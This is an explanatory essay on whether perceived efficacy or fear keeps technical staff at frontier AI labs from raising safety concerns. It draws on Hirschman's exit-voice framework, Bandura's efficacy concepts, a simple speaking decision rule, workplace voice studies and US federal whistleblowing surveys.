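# Perceived efficacy and whether technical staff raise safety concerns inside AI labs

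## What does raising a safety concern involve, and what is perceived efficacy?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its technical staff are the engineers and research scientists who train those models, test them for dangerous abilities and build their safeguards. They often see a safety problem before their managers do, and well before anyone outside the company. Whether they report it depends partly on perceived efficacy, an employee's estimate of how likely raising a concern is to change the outcome.

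Suppose an engineer at an AI lab is reading the logs of a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a new model could give someone serious help with, say, building a biological weapon. The test is part of the lab's safety framework, a published policy on which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it must have at given levels of capability. The model scored low, but the engineer notices that the test software cut off every long answer at a fixed length and that the graders marked the cut-off answers as failures. The low score may reflect the software rather than the model. The launch is a week away, and a proper rerun would take ten days.

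Nobody has lied, and the model may well be harmless, but the engineer still has to decide what to do with what she knows. She can mention it to a colleague, tell her manager, or escalate, which means taking the concern past her manager to someone with more authority inside the company. She can also use a formal reporting channel, if the lab has one, or go outside the company to a regulator or a journalist. Both of these count as whistleblowing, which is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Otherwise, she can resign, quietly or with a public explanation, or say nothing and let the launch go ahead.

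Few outsiders could find the flaw themselves, because the logs are on the lab's own servers. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do. In a passage that Quartz reprinted, the signatories called employees "among the few people" able to hold the labs accountable while effective government oversight is missing. California's SB 53, enacted since then, still relies heavily on insiders to disclose the specifics of a risk. Labs must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, they don't have to report those specifics, or update the assessment when they discover a new risk, until harm has occurred.

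Under the same law, it is hard to say who the relevant insiders are. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law itself. For a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear exactly who that includes. The engineer who runs the capability test probably qualifies. A colleague on the training team who came across the same logs might not. Contractors do not, so if they graded the cut-off answers, the people closest to the flaw have the least protection. Contractors often outnumber employees in the industry, as San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

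### Exit, voice and silence

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Hirschman defined voice as "any attempt at all to change, rather than escape from" a bad state of affairs (quoted in Huang, Wilkinson and Barry, *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence*, 2023). Loyalty, the attachment that makes leaving painful, affects which option people choose. Hirschman developed the formal theory for consumers who stop buying a product or complain about it. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* credits Freeman and Medoff (1984) with first applying it to employment.

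In a later essay on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, and voice as requiring time, effort and even money. A customer can switch brands without losing anything, but an engineer who resigns gives up her salary, colleagues and access to the logs. In an extract reprinted in 1994 as *Exit, voice, loyalty*, Hirschman also argued that voice suffers badly when the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members leave. Writing about the hippies, he remarked that a sufficiently spectacular exit comes close to voice, because the people leaving still mean to influence those they leave behind. A resignation with a public explanation combines exit and voice in this way.

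Management researchers later narrowed the meaning of voice. Elizabeth Morrison, whose reviews organised the field, defines it as informal, discretionary communication directed upwards and meant to improve something. *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (Morrison, 2023) excludes talk among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. That is too narrow for the engineer, who could do either, while Hirschman's "any attempt at all" is rather too wide. A better definition of voice is raising a problem or an idea, on one's own initiative, with people who could act on it. Telling a manager, a hotline or a regulator therefore counts, and telling a colleague at the next desk counts only if that colleague can get the test rerun.

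Hirschman said less about people who stay and say nothing. Pinder and Harlos (2001), in *Employee silence*, took up that case and treated silence as more than passive agreement. They defined it as withholding one's honest view of circumstances at work from people one thinks can change them. By this definition, someone who complains only to family or powerless colleagues can still be silent. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, made explicit that someone with no concern to report is not silent. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a quiet safety team has no concerns or is withholding them.

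There are also different kinds of silence, and the difference between resignation and fear matters most for perceived efficacy. In acquiescent silence, people have given up. Pinder and Harlos described them as accepting their circumstances as normal, with limited awareness that anything else is possible. They used "quiescence" for silence that is uncomfortable and deliberate, in which employees know that something is wrong and that alternatives exist but hold back out of fear, often mixed with anger and cynicism. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) sorts silence by motive. It keeps "acquiescent" for resignation and uses "defensive" for self-protective silence driven by fear, which is much the same as quiescence.

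Pinder and Harlos expected a small outside prompt to get a frightened employee to speak up, whereas a resigned one would need something large and public, and would first have to stop seeing the situation as inevitable. Their example was the wave of assault and harassment allegations in the Canadian military in 1998, when the first published accounts dispelled the belief that anyone who complained belonged to a deviant minority. Their chapter is theoretical, with no data of its own, and it concerns people who have themselves suffered an injustice, which an engineer who finds a broken test has not. The distinction probably applies to that engineer too, but it needs evidence from people who saw a hazard to others.

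Silence ordinarily means knowingly withholding a concern, which doesn't fit well with the idea that acquiescence is less than fully conscious. If that idea is right, a deeply acquiescent engineer may glance at the cut-off answers, think that tests here are always like this, and never form a concern to withhold. A survey asking staff how often they have kept quiet about a problem would miss her.

Managers also have trouble telling the difference. Van Dyne and colleagues argued that observers are more likely to misjudge the reasons for silence than the reasons for speech, because speech gives them some content to interpret. A manager can mistake resignation for admirable restraint and leave it alone, or mistake silence meant to protect a colleague for disengagement and punish it.

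### "I can make the case" and "making it will change something"

Resignation can have two sources, which the psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished in *Self-efficacy* (1977). An efficacy expectation, or self-efficacy, is the conviction that one can successfully carry out the behaviour an outcome requires. An outcome expectancy is the estimate that the behaviour will lead to the outcome. The engineer has low self-efficacy if she doubts that she can show, in terms a statistician would accept, that the cut-off answers altered the score. If she is sure of her analysis but equally sure that the launch date will hold whatever she writes, she has high self-efficacy and a low outcome expectancy.

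In reporting, perceived efficacy mainly means the outcome expectation, which is how strongly a person expects that speaking up will change something. Futility is the lowest level of this expectation, the belief that nothing will change whatever one says. Huang and colleagues define voice efficacy similarly, as the extent to which people believe that their voice would lead to desirable outcomes.

The word "mainly" is needed because doubts about oneself also affect the estimate. Bandura (1982), in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, conceded that the results people expect depend largely on how well they think they will perform. The two judgements diverge when results depend little on the quality of the performance, as when neither a careful memo nor a sloppy one would delay a launch. Suppose one engineer is 90% sure she can make a sound case for a delay but gives a sound case only a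 10% chance of succeeding. Another is only 10% sure of making a sound case but gives one a 90% chance of succeeding. If a poor case achieves nothing, both put their chances at 9%. An hour with a statistician would help the second engineer a lot but do nearly nothing for the first, because her managers would have to change.

Bandura drew the same practical conclusion, that people who doubt their own abilities need to build skills and confidence, while people who expect no response need a different environment. His predictions also count against any simple link between futility and silence. People who lack confidence give up easily when their efforts fail. Confident people in an unresponsive setting tend to try harder, then protest and organise, and then leave if change proves difficult and they have somewhere else to go. AI researchers with good job prospects fit that description fairly well.

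Huang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by looking at motive. They propose that when an organisation neither hears nor acts on what staff tell it, employees who simply want to help the organisation fall silent, while those with a sense of injustice turn to "conflictual voice", which includes whistleblowing. They don't test these propositions, but taken together with Bandura's account, the propositions suggest that one person's perceived efficacy can differ between routes for raising a concern. The engineer may expect that telling her manager would achieve nothing but that telling a regulator would achieve a good deal. She may also expect nothing from a memo of her own but much more from one with forty signatures. Her confidence in the joint memo would be an example of collective efficacy, a group's shared belief that it can bring about a result by acting together.

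### A rule for deciding whether to speak

A simple inequality puts these considerations in one place. The employee speaks if

pB + D > c

where p is the added chance of change that comes from speaking, B is the value of the change, D is the worth of speaking regardless of the result, and c is the expected cost. The cost includes time and awkwardness as well as the risk of retaliation, meaning harm done to an employee because he or she raised a concern. Psychological safety, the belief that one will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up, lowers c. It does nothing directly for p.

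The form of the rule comes from the study of elections. Anthony Downs had worked out that in an electorate of 100 million, a single vote is so unlikely to matter that even a slight inconvenience should keep people at home. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook answered in 1968 by adding the term D. Wikisum's *Riker and Ordeshook*, an archived set of reading notes, describes D as covering civic duty and the satisfaction of voting. The engineer has a much better chance of making a difference than the voter, since she may be one of five people who know about the flaw.

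Let a rerun of the test be worth 100 to her, on a scale where the trouble of asking for it costs 5.

| p | B | D | c | pB + D | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Stays silent |
| 2% | 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | Stays silent |
| 6% | 100 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Speaks |
| 2% | 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Speaks |

When D is zero, she speaks only if p exceeds c/B, which is initially 5%. Halving c lowers this threshold to 2.5%, which is enough to make her speak if she estimates p at 4%, but not if she estimates it at 2%. Protection from retaliation can therefore change her decision, but its effect across employees depends on their estimates of p, which only evidence can establish. If p and D are both zero, no amount of protection will make her speak, because even a report with no risk of retaliation takes time.

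High stakes favor raising a concern even when the chance of success is low. An engineer who believes that a botched test could let through a model that could help kill thousands of people might set B at 10,000, and then a one in a thousand chance of success is worth 10, twice the cost. Many people who choose safety work presumably set B high. If they reason this way, a merely poor chance of success should not be enough to keep them silent. But B has to allow for the possibility that the engineer is wrong about the test, and a newcomer may lower it a lot for that reason.

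Because p is an added chance, it also depends on what others have already reported. If three colleagues have already reported the cut-off answers, a fourth report adds almost nothing, however responsive the manager is. The engineer's p is then close to zero, but she thinks the problem is being dealt with. If a questionnaire asked only whether her own report would make a difference, she would give the same answer as someone who thinks reporting is futile.

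Both p and c in the rule are the employee's estimates. The true chance that a report will change the launch may be higher or lower than she thinks. If she never reports her concern, it makes no difference that her manager would have delayed the launch.

### What the rule leaves out

In a 2014 review, Morrison argued that the decision to speak up depends mainly on two judgements, whether speaking will change anything and whether it is safe, which correspond to p and c. But Morrison also argued that much silence involves no weighing of this kind. Fear can cut deliberation short. People also hold implicit voice theories, which are taken-for-granted beliefs that it is dangerous to challenge a superior, and they apply them even to an approachable boss. An engineer who learned in her first job never to embarrass a manager before a deadline may keep quiet about the test without ever considering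 p.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as calculation. Kish-Gephart, Detert, Treviño and Edmondson (2009) distinguished four routes to silence: a freeze response, a quick match to a familiar danger, slow deliberation, and habit. They used the word "calculus" only for slow deliberation. *Calculus of Voice*, an essay on psychological safety, counters that a computation too fast to notice is still a computation. The disagreement matters in practice because good experiences might eventually revise a habit that rests on an old estimate of p, but if the habit rests on no such estimate, a more responsive manager may make little difference for years.

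The rule also leaves out the options between speaking up fully and staying silent. *Calculus of Voice* lists softening the message as a common one, along with changing it to please the listener. The engineer might ask in a meeting, "Are we happy with the length limit on that test?" and let the matter drop when someone says yes. This is less risky for her, but it probably also lowers p. She may later remember having raised the issue when her manager remembers only a question about a setting.

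Loyalty does not fit neatly under any of the four letters. She may speak up out of loyalty because she cares what the lab releases, or stay quiet to spare a friend who ran the test. Van Dyne and colleagues called this kind of silence prosocial and distinguished it from silence motivated by fear or resignation.

The remaining term, D, is the easiest to misuse. Some such term seems necessary, because plenty of people speak up against poor odds when they could not respect themselves otherwise, and one section of Hirschman's later essay concerns situations in which the cost of voice turns into a benefit. But an investigator who can set D at any value can explain any decision after the fact. A 2006 retrospective note on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* acknowledges the worry that adding D made voting rational only by making rationality a tautology. Wikisum adds a second objection, that duty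 does not explain why voters abandon candidates who cannot win. Employees who choose when and to whom they speak likewise behave as though p matters to them. To learn how much it matters, researchers have to measure employees' expectations before the employees decide whether to speak, rather than infer those expectations from the decision.

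## Do employees who expect no effect speak up less?

In most workplace studies, employees who expect no effect do speak up less, though the relation is moderate and its causal direction is hard to establish. Few researchers have asked employees what they expect before they decide whether to speak. Most have surveyed expectations and speaking up at the same time, and many have measured something close to perceived efficacy, such as how open the boss seems to suggestions or how much power an employee feels she has.

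### Guessing how the boss will react

Researchers who followed Hirschman tried to predict which option a dissatisfied employee would choose. They added neglect, in which someone stays but lets the work slide, to exit, voice and loyalty. In *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988) explained the choice by job satisfaction, how much people had invested in the job and how good their alternatives were. They did not include what people expected speaking up to achieve.

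Hirschman's model predicted voice less well than any other response. As Saunders, Sheppard and colleagues (1992) recount in *Employee Voice to Supervisors*, Withey and Cooper (1989) offered two reasons in *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*: researchers had defined voice too loosely, and an employee deciding whether to speak up has to guess how somebody else will respond. Resigning involves much less guesswork because it gets the employee out whatever the boss thinks.

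Saunders and colleagues surveyed 389 employed people taking evening business classes at a Canadian university. The respondents' opinions of their bosses fell into two dimensions. Responsiveness was whether the boss handled concerns promptly and fairly and acted to correct them. Approachability was whether employees knew what reaction to expect and how stressful they found it to bring a concern. People who rated their boss as more responsive said they were more likely to raise eight kinds of problem (a correlation of 0.37), and those who found their boss harder to approach said they were less likely to (−0.41). Together, the two dimensions accounted for 19% of the variance in how likely people said they were to speak up.

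Perceived responsiveness is close to perceived efficacy, so the correlation of 0.37 is a fairly direct estimate of how strongly efficacy is related to readiness to speak up. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people who see their boss as more responsive than average are also above average in readiness to speak up, compared with 38% of those who see their boss as less responsive. People who expect little effect are less likely to say they would speak up, but many say they would anyway.

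Employees also disagree about the same supervisor. In a separate study of university support staff, Saunders and colleagues found that staff members' ratings of a shared supervisor correlated at only 0.11 in one year and 0.13 in the next. Supervisors probably treat some staff better than others, and staff probably interpret the same treatment differently. Either way, one engineer's expectations would be a poor guide to those of a colleague with the same supervisor.

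### Openness, power and the people nearby

Later researchers more often asked about the manager's general manner. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, studied a chain of casual restaurants. They first surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager's behaviour and how much they themselves spoke up, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months. The leadership measures explained an additional 6% of the variance in speaking up in the first study and 2% in the second, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*. A correlation of 0.14 would explain about 2%. The second study's figure was 8% without controlling for how much each person had spoken up earlier.

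Those numbers look small beside a pooled estimate for transformational leadership, which means leading by vision and inspiration. *Could transformational leadership predict employee voice behaviour?* combines 44 correlations from 14,473 people and finds a correlation of 0.48 between this style and voice, equivalent to 23% of the variance. But when Detert and Burris controlled for earlier voice in their second study, transformational leadership no longer predicted voice, while openness still did. Some of the 0.48 may therefore come from people who speak up often under any manager and who think well of the one they have.

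Neither leadership measure is a measure of perceived efficacy, and Detert and Burris tested psychological safety as the explanation for the relation between openness and voice. It accounted for part of the relation in the first study and all of it in the second. The restaurant results are good evidence that staff speak more to open managers, but much weaker evidence that they do so because they expect their suggestions to change something.

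Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar (2011), in *Speaking Up in Groups*, studied a belief closer to perceived efficacy and employees more like those in an AI lab. They surveyed 253 engineers in 42 groups that designed and ran measuring instruments at a chemical company in India. The engineers rated how capable their teammates felt of speaking up effectively and how safe their teammates felt doing so. Each group's leader separately rated how much each member spoke up, so different people reported the beliefs and the behaviour.

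Morrison and colleagues averaged the two beliefs into a "voice climate" score on a seven-point scale. Each additional point was associated with about a third of a point more voice, which leaders also rated on a seven-point scale, after controlling for members' satisfaction, how strongly they identified with the group and how fair they thought the leader was. Groups' climate scores ranged from 2.86 to 5.79, so by this estimate the groups with the highest and lowest scores would differ by nearly one point in voice. All the groups belonged to one division of one company and presumably heard the same messages from senior management.

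Morrison and colleagues meant "voice efficacy" to include the belief that others will take input seriously and act on it, but the engineers rated only whether teammates felt "capable of effectively" doing things like making recommendations. An engineer could rate the team highly on that and still expect head office to ignore its recommendations. In Bandura's terms, the wording leans towards self-efficacy. The questions also concerned the team's beliefs, so the engineers never reported what they expected for themselves. Ratings of efficacy and safety correlated at 0.79 across groups, and either one alone gave virtually the same results as the average of the two. The study therefore could not identify which belief affects whether engineers speak up.

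Of these studies, the one that deals most directly with hazards also found that coworkers matter. Tucker, Chmiel and Turner (2008), in *Perceived Organizational Support for Safety and Employee Safety Voice*, surveyed 213 urban bus drivers in the United Kingdom about speaking out to change unsafe conditions. Drivers who thought the company supported safety spoke out more, but perceived support from coworkers fully accounted for that relation. Support is not the same as expected effect, since a driver might count on colleagues to back a complaint about brakes without thinking that the depot will repair them.

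Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan studied power and speaking up through a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of people in a wide range of industries. *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See's summary of this work, gives no effect sizes. People who felt they had little power relative to others at work spoke up less. This effect was significantly weaker among those who regarded the supervisor as open to input. In the decision rule, feeling powerless probably lowers p, the added chance of change, and raises c, the expected cost, because a person without power is easier to ignore and to punish. An open supervisor could offset either change.

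Huang and colleagues, who offer theory and no data, try to explain where such expectations come from. They define "contextual voice efficacy" as the extent to which an organisation allows employees who speak up to be heard and have an effect. This differs from the confidence a person carries from job to job, so the same engineer could have a lot of it at one lab and almost none at the next. Huang and colleagues propose that formal schemes such as grievance procedures raise it, especially where managers are open. In support, they cite a 2005 study in which a participative climate was associated with less silence, especially in units with more formal schemes for involving staff. They also propose that where management's own channels fail, venting in employees' chat groups further weakens people's belief in speaking up. Nobody has tested that last idea in an AI lab, though it would not be hard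 to do.

### Which comes first, the expectation or the speaking?

Nearly all of these results are correlations, and speaking up could lead employees to expect a response rather than the reverse, since people who speak up and are heard come to expect it. CCL's *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2023), a paper on listening by leaders, describes this loop. When a leader listens, employees take it as a signal that speaking up is safe and worthwhile, which may make them more likely to do it again.

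Suppose a group of employees all start out thinking that raising a concern has a 30% chance of changing anything. Half of them speak up often because they are talkative, and the other half rarely do. If managers act on 60% of concerns, the talkative half will learn this and raise their estimate towards 60%, while the quiet half stay at 30%. A survey a year later will show that people with higher expectations speak up more, even though their expectations didn't cause them to.

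If managers act on only one concern in ten, the talkative half's estimate of the chance that managers will act falls towards 10%, and the same survey finds that the most pessimistic people speak up most. This reverse causation, in which speaking up changes what people expect, can inflate the correlation in a company that listens and hide a real effect of expectations in one that doesn't. In practice, some of the talkative half would give up after being ignored. That is the effect researchers want to isolate, but a single survey can't distinguish these people from those who were always quiet.

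A third factor can also produce a correlation between expecting an effect and speaking up. A good manager may fix problems quickly and be pleasant to talk to, and a cheerful employee may rate her boss and her own candour highly. The studies differ in how well their designs rule out such factors.

| Study | Design | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | One survey of drivers | Speaking that shaped perceptions of support; the driver's temperament |
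| Saunders and colleagues, evening students | One survey of employees | Speaking that shaped opinions of the boss; the employee's temperament |
| Morrison and colleagues | One survey, with voice rated by leaders | Speaking that shaped the group's beliefs; a good leader who produced both |
| Detert and Burris, shift managers | Ten months, with earlier voice held constant | Other differences between restaurants |
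| Saunders and colleagues, university staff | Two surveys a year apart | Chance, in a small sample; other qualities of the supervisor |
| Morrison and See, laboratory | Experiment | Powerlessness that works through fear as well as low expectations |

The survey of university staff offers the clearest test of whether employees' opinions of a supervisor affect their readiness to speak up, or the reverse. Saunders and colleagues questioned 57 supervisors, middle managers and professional employees twice, a year apart. Among the 35 who kept the same supervisor, the first year's opinion of how the supervisor handled concerns correlated at 0.46 with the second year's readiness to speak. Among the 22 who changed supervisor, opinion of the old supervisor correlated at −0.12 with readiness to speak to the new one. If talkative or cheerful people simply rated every supervisor well, the first year's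 opinion should have predicted readiness to speak in both groups. Readiness to speak in the first year did not predict opinions of the supervisor in the second, in either group.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that employees' opinions of their supervisors affected whether they spoke up, and not the reverse, but a sample of 57 people is too small to establish that. Only 22 of them changed supervisors, so the true correlation in that group could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.3, and the study could easily have missed a modest effect in the reverse direction. The study also measured how likely people said they were to speak up, leaving open how far they would follow through. The comparison does make it unlikely that temperament alone explains the result. However, it can't separate the effect of believing a supervisor is responsive from the effect of the supervisor's actual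 responsiveness, because people who kept their supervisor kept both.

An experiment can show which way causation runs, because the experimenter sets the condition before anyone speaks. The experiment by Morrison, See and Pan is therefore the best evidence here that a state of mind close to futility causes silence. But it tested the sense of power rather than futility itself, and a laboratory task rarely puts a career at risk. A more exact experiment would vary only the chance that a report changes the decision, hold the risk to the reporter constant, and record who reports. Managers could approximate this inside a company by publishing what happened to past concerns in some departments before others.

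Pooling correlational studies does not establish causation, but it can show which predictors are most strongly related to each kind of voice. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) separates promotive voice, which offers ideas for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns of harm. More than a third of the predictors examined, including psychological safety and leaders' openness, were related differently to the two forms. Promotive voice was associated with better job performance and prohibitive voice with worse.

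The engineer who reports the cut-off answers in the capability test is giving a warning. The leaders at the chemical company rated their engineers on statements such as whether they speak up "with ideas for new projects", so that study's findings may apply more to proposing a better test than to objecting to a launch. According to Morrison's 2023 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, giving a warning makes the speaker more anxious, while offering an idea makes her prouder. Other things being equal, a warning probably needs a higher p to be worth giving.

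### People who speak without expecting a result

Some findings suggest that lower expectations don't always mean less voice. *Exploring Nonlinearity in Employee Voice* (Tangirala and Ramanujam, 2008) found a U-shaped relation between speaking up and personal control, which is employees' sense of autonomy and impact at work. Employees who felt they had very little control or a great deal of it spoke up more than those in between.

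*Individual, group, and leader influences on employee communication in high-reliability contexts*, a doctoral dissertation based on research in a hospital, reports that the link between perceived control and speaking up depends on how strongly employees identify with the organisation. Among employees who felt they had little control, those who identified weakly with the organisation were more likely to speak up than those who identified strongly. Among employees who felt they had a lot of control, the reverse was true.

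The U-shape does not prove that people speak while expecting nothing. Control over one's work is broader than the chance that one report will succeed, and people with little control may have more to complain about. In the rule, having more to complain about means a larger B, the value of the change, which can make up for a small p even if D, the worth of speaking regardless of the result, is zero.

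Duty fits D better. Chamberlin and colleagues compared how much each predictor contributes when it overlaps with others. Among attitudes towards the job and the organisation, they found that felt responsibility, the sense that it is one's own job to put things right, was highly dominant. This is probably the best evidence for D, since researchers measured the feeling directly. But the feeling isn't independent of p, because people tend to feel more responsible for problems that they think they can do something about. The influence may also run the other way. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lebel and Patil in which the wish to benefit others increased people's confidence in their own voice, and that confidence was associated with speaking up. If so, some of the people who seem to speak up out of duty, despite expecting little effect, do so partly because duty makes them expect more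 of an effect.

When an employee speaks up in anger, it often matters whom she has given up on. Huang and colleagues cite research on workplace health and safety in which employees first raise a concern informally and may later turn to their union if the employer is unwilling to respond. An employee who turns to the union has lost hope in the manager but presumably not in the union, so a survey about the manager would wrongly count her as speaking up despite expecting no effect. Anger expressed only for the satisfaction of telling the boss what one thinks does belong in D.

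A wish to be on record is harder to classify, because it can fall under either D or pB. In the 2014 review *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison noted that people also speak up for reasons of image, career or identity. The engineer may send a dated memo about the flawed test even if she is certain that the launch will go ahead. If she does it to be able to live with herself, her motive is D. If she wants proof of her warning in case of an inquiry, her motive is another pB, but the outcome she expects comes later and mainly affects her own standing. Offering staff a fully anonymous way to raise concerns could help tell the two motives apart, because it should still attract people moved by conscience but not those who want a record.

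None of these researchers counted the employees who speak up despite seeing no chance of any effect. The moderate correlations are consistent with many such employees, but they could equally arise because some people misjudge their boss, feel strongly about the problem or have spare time.

### From restaurants and hospitals to AI labs

The restaurant employees and the AI researcher can both find another job. Detert and Burris suggested that the effects they found might lie near the lower bound because restaurant staff can take their skills to "the store down the street", and that a manager's openness may matter more to people whose skills or circumstances tie them to one firm. By that reasoning, perceived efficacy might matter relatively little to a researcher whom several labs would like to hire.

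However, Rusbult and colleagues found that good alternatives encouraged voice as well as exit, and discouraged patient waiting. An employee with good alternatives has a lower c, so she can speak up at a lower p. She can also leave, and may stop trying to improve the company before she goes. In *Quitting before leaving*, Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) found that, among 499 restaurant managers, those who intended to leave spoke up less. For researchers with other offers, perceived efficacy may therefore affect whether they raise a concern inside the company more than whether they act on it at all. High pay complicates this, because an employee with many unvested shares is less free than her job offers suggest.

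Even people with a strong sense of mission seem to speak up less when they expect no effect. Morrison and colleagues found that engineers who identified strongly with their group spoke up far more where the climate was good, while those who identified weakly spoke up little in any climate. A one-point rise in identification, on a five-point scale, went with 1.21 points more voice in groups with a favourable climate and only 0.33 in groups with an unfavourable one. Devoted hospital staff who had little control were also quiet. Together, these findings suggest that low expectations may reduce voice most among the people who care most.

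But those employees identified with a team or an employer, and a safety researcher may identify with a cause. She might have joined the lab because she fears what it is building, and feel no loyalty to the company. By the measures used in the hospital, she would count as weakly identified, one of the people who speak up even when they have little control. Another researcher with the same fears may believe that the lab has to succeed for the technology to turn out well, and see a delayed launch as a loss for the mission. Studies of labs would need to measure attachment to the company and to the cause separately, because the two could change the effect of perceived efficacy in opposite directions.

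A restaurant's general manager can change how the kitchen closes tonight, but an AI researcher's manager may have no power to delay a launch. *Speaking up to higher-ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) found in interviews that employees named leaders two to five levels above them as reasons to see speaking up as risky or futile nearly as often as they named their immediate bosses. An engineer might find her own manager open and responsive but keep quiet because she thinks the chief executive has already decided. A survey that asked only about her manager could miss that reason.

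## Which silences people more, futility or fear?

When researchers ask people why they kept quiet at work, futility is usually a more common answer than fear of retaliation. But many people also worry about being disliked or labelled, and if those worries count as fear, fear may be the more common reason. Studies that compare people who often withhold concerns with people who rarely do also point towards fear.

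### The reasons people give

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Ten people (25%) gave futility as a reason, with remarks such as "why bother", and nine (22.5%) feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. Slightly more people feared being given a label such as "troublemaker" (12) or damaging relationships they relied on (11). Eight did not want to harm or embarrass someone else.

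One more person cited futility than fear of punishment, which is not a meaningful difference in a sample of 40. If fear also includes fear of being labeled or damaging relationships, at least 12 people were afraid, and possibly many more, because people could give several reasons and the published counts don't show the overlap. The interviewers also asked about times when people had felt unable to speak openly. That wording fits fear better than futility, because someone who thinks a complaint is pointless is still able to make it.

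In a larger US survey that Detert, Burris and Harrison described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2010, more than 25% of respondents kept quiet about routine problems and possible improvements to avoid wasting their time, and about 20% did so because they feared the consequences. Another article that Burris co-wrote, quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?*, gives the figures as 26% and 20%. The sample was 439 full-time employees, according to Some Selected Stories' *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, and a six-point gap in a sample that size is close to what chance alone could produce. The gap was wider in a large multinational company, where futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. Withholding did not differ by education or income in the US survey, which therefore gives no sign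 that well-paid, highly educated staff withhold less.

Both studies mostly concern everyday problems. The best figures on people who had seen wrongdoing come from *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), a report by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals and studies the civil service. In 1980 and 1983, the board asked federal employees whether they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, whether they had reported it, and if not, why not. Both times, about 70% of those who had seen such activity had not reported it.

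The Merit Systems Protection Board asked again in 1992, for *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993). In 2010 it asked more than 40,000 employees, most of whom had seen no wrongdoing, what would affect whether they reported it if they did. *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) reports their answers.

| Survey | Who answered | Futility | Fear of retaliation or other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
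| Milliken and colleagues | 40 employees | 25% | 22.5% |
| Detert and colleagues | 439 employees | 26% | 20% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1980 | Silent observers of wrongdoing, 14 agencies | 53% | 20% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1983 | Silent observers, same 14 agencies | 53% | 37% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1992 | Silent observers, whole executive branch | 59% | 33% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | All respondents, on a hypothetical case | 54% | 39% |

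Futility leads in every row, and by a wide margin in the federal surveys. Between 1980 and 1983, the share of silent observers who thought reporting too risky for themselves nearly doubled, but observers were no more likely to stay silent. This also seems to count against fear as the main cause of silence. Perhaps the people who became afraid were mostly those who already thought reporting was pointless.

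However, the observers in the two years may have seen different kinds of wrongdoing. The share of employees who had seen any fell from 45% in 1980 to 25% in 1983, and the share of silent observers who thought the matter too unimportant to report fell from 12% to 1%. If the 1983 cases were more serious, people may have been both more eager to report them and more afraid to, and these effects could have cancelled out.

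Another result from 1983 supports the fear explanation. Employees with 30 or more years of service reported 42% of the time, while no group with shorter service exceeded 31%. The Merit Systems Protection Board suggested that people who could retire had less to fear. That is plausible, but long service also brings contacts and authority, which make others more likely to act on a report.

### How much of the lead is real?

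The 2010 questionnaire split fear of consequences into many items, including dismissal, a poor appraisal, lost promotion, lost training and trouble with coworkers. The 39% in the table covers only one item, retaliation of a kind not listed elsewhere. The share of people who feared at least one of these consequences could well exceed the 54% who thought nothing would be done.

The same employees rated the two motives almost equally when asked what would encourage them to report. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that 57% thought it very important that someone would correct the problem, and 59% thought it very important that they would be protected from reprisal. In 1992 both figures were 69%.

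The board nevertheless concluded in 2011 that whether the agency would act mattered more than any fear of unpleasant consequences. In its chart, 90% of respondents rated correcting the problem as "very" or "somewhat" important, and 62% rated protection that way. But in the report's appendix, the percentages for the question about protection add up to only 77%, while those for the other questions add up to about 100%. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the "somewhat important" figure, which is only 2.5%. If the missing 23% belong there, the share for protection is about 85%, and the gap shrinks from 28 percentage points to about 5.

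People may also misstate their reasons for staying silent. Saying that a report would have been pointless is more comfortable than admitting fear, and someone who was afraid may later come to believe that nobody would have listened.

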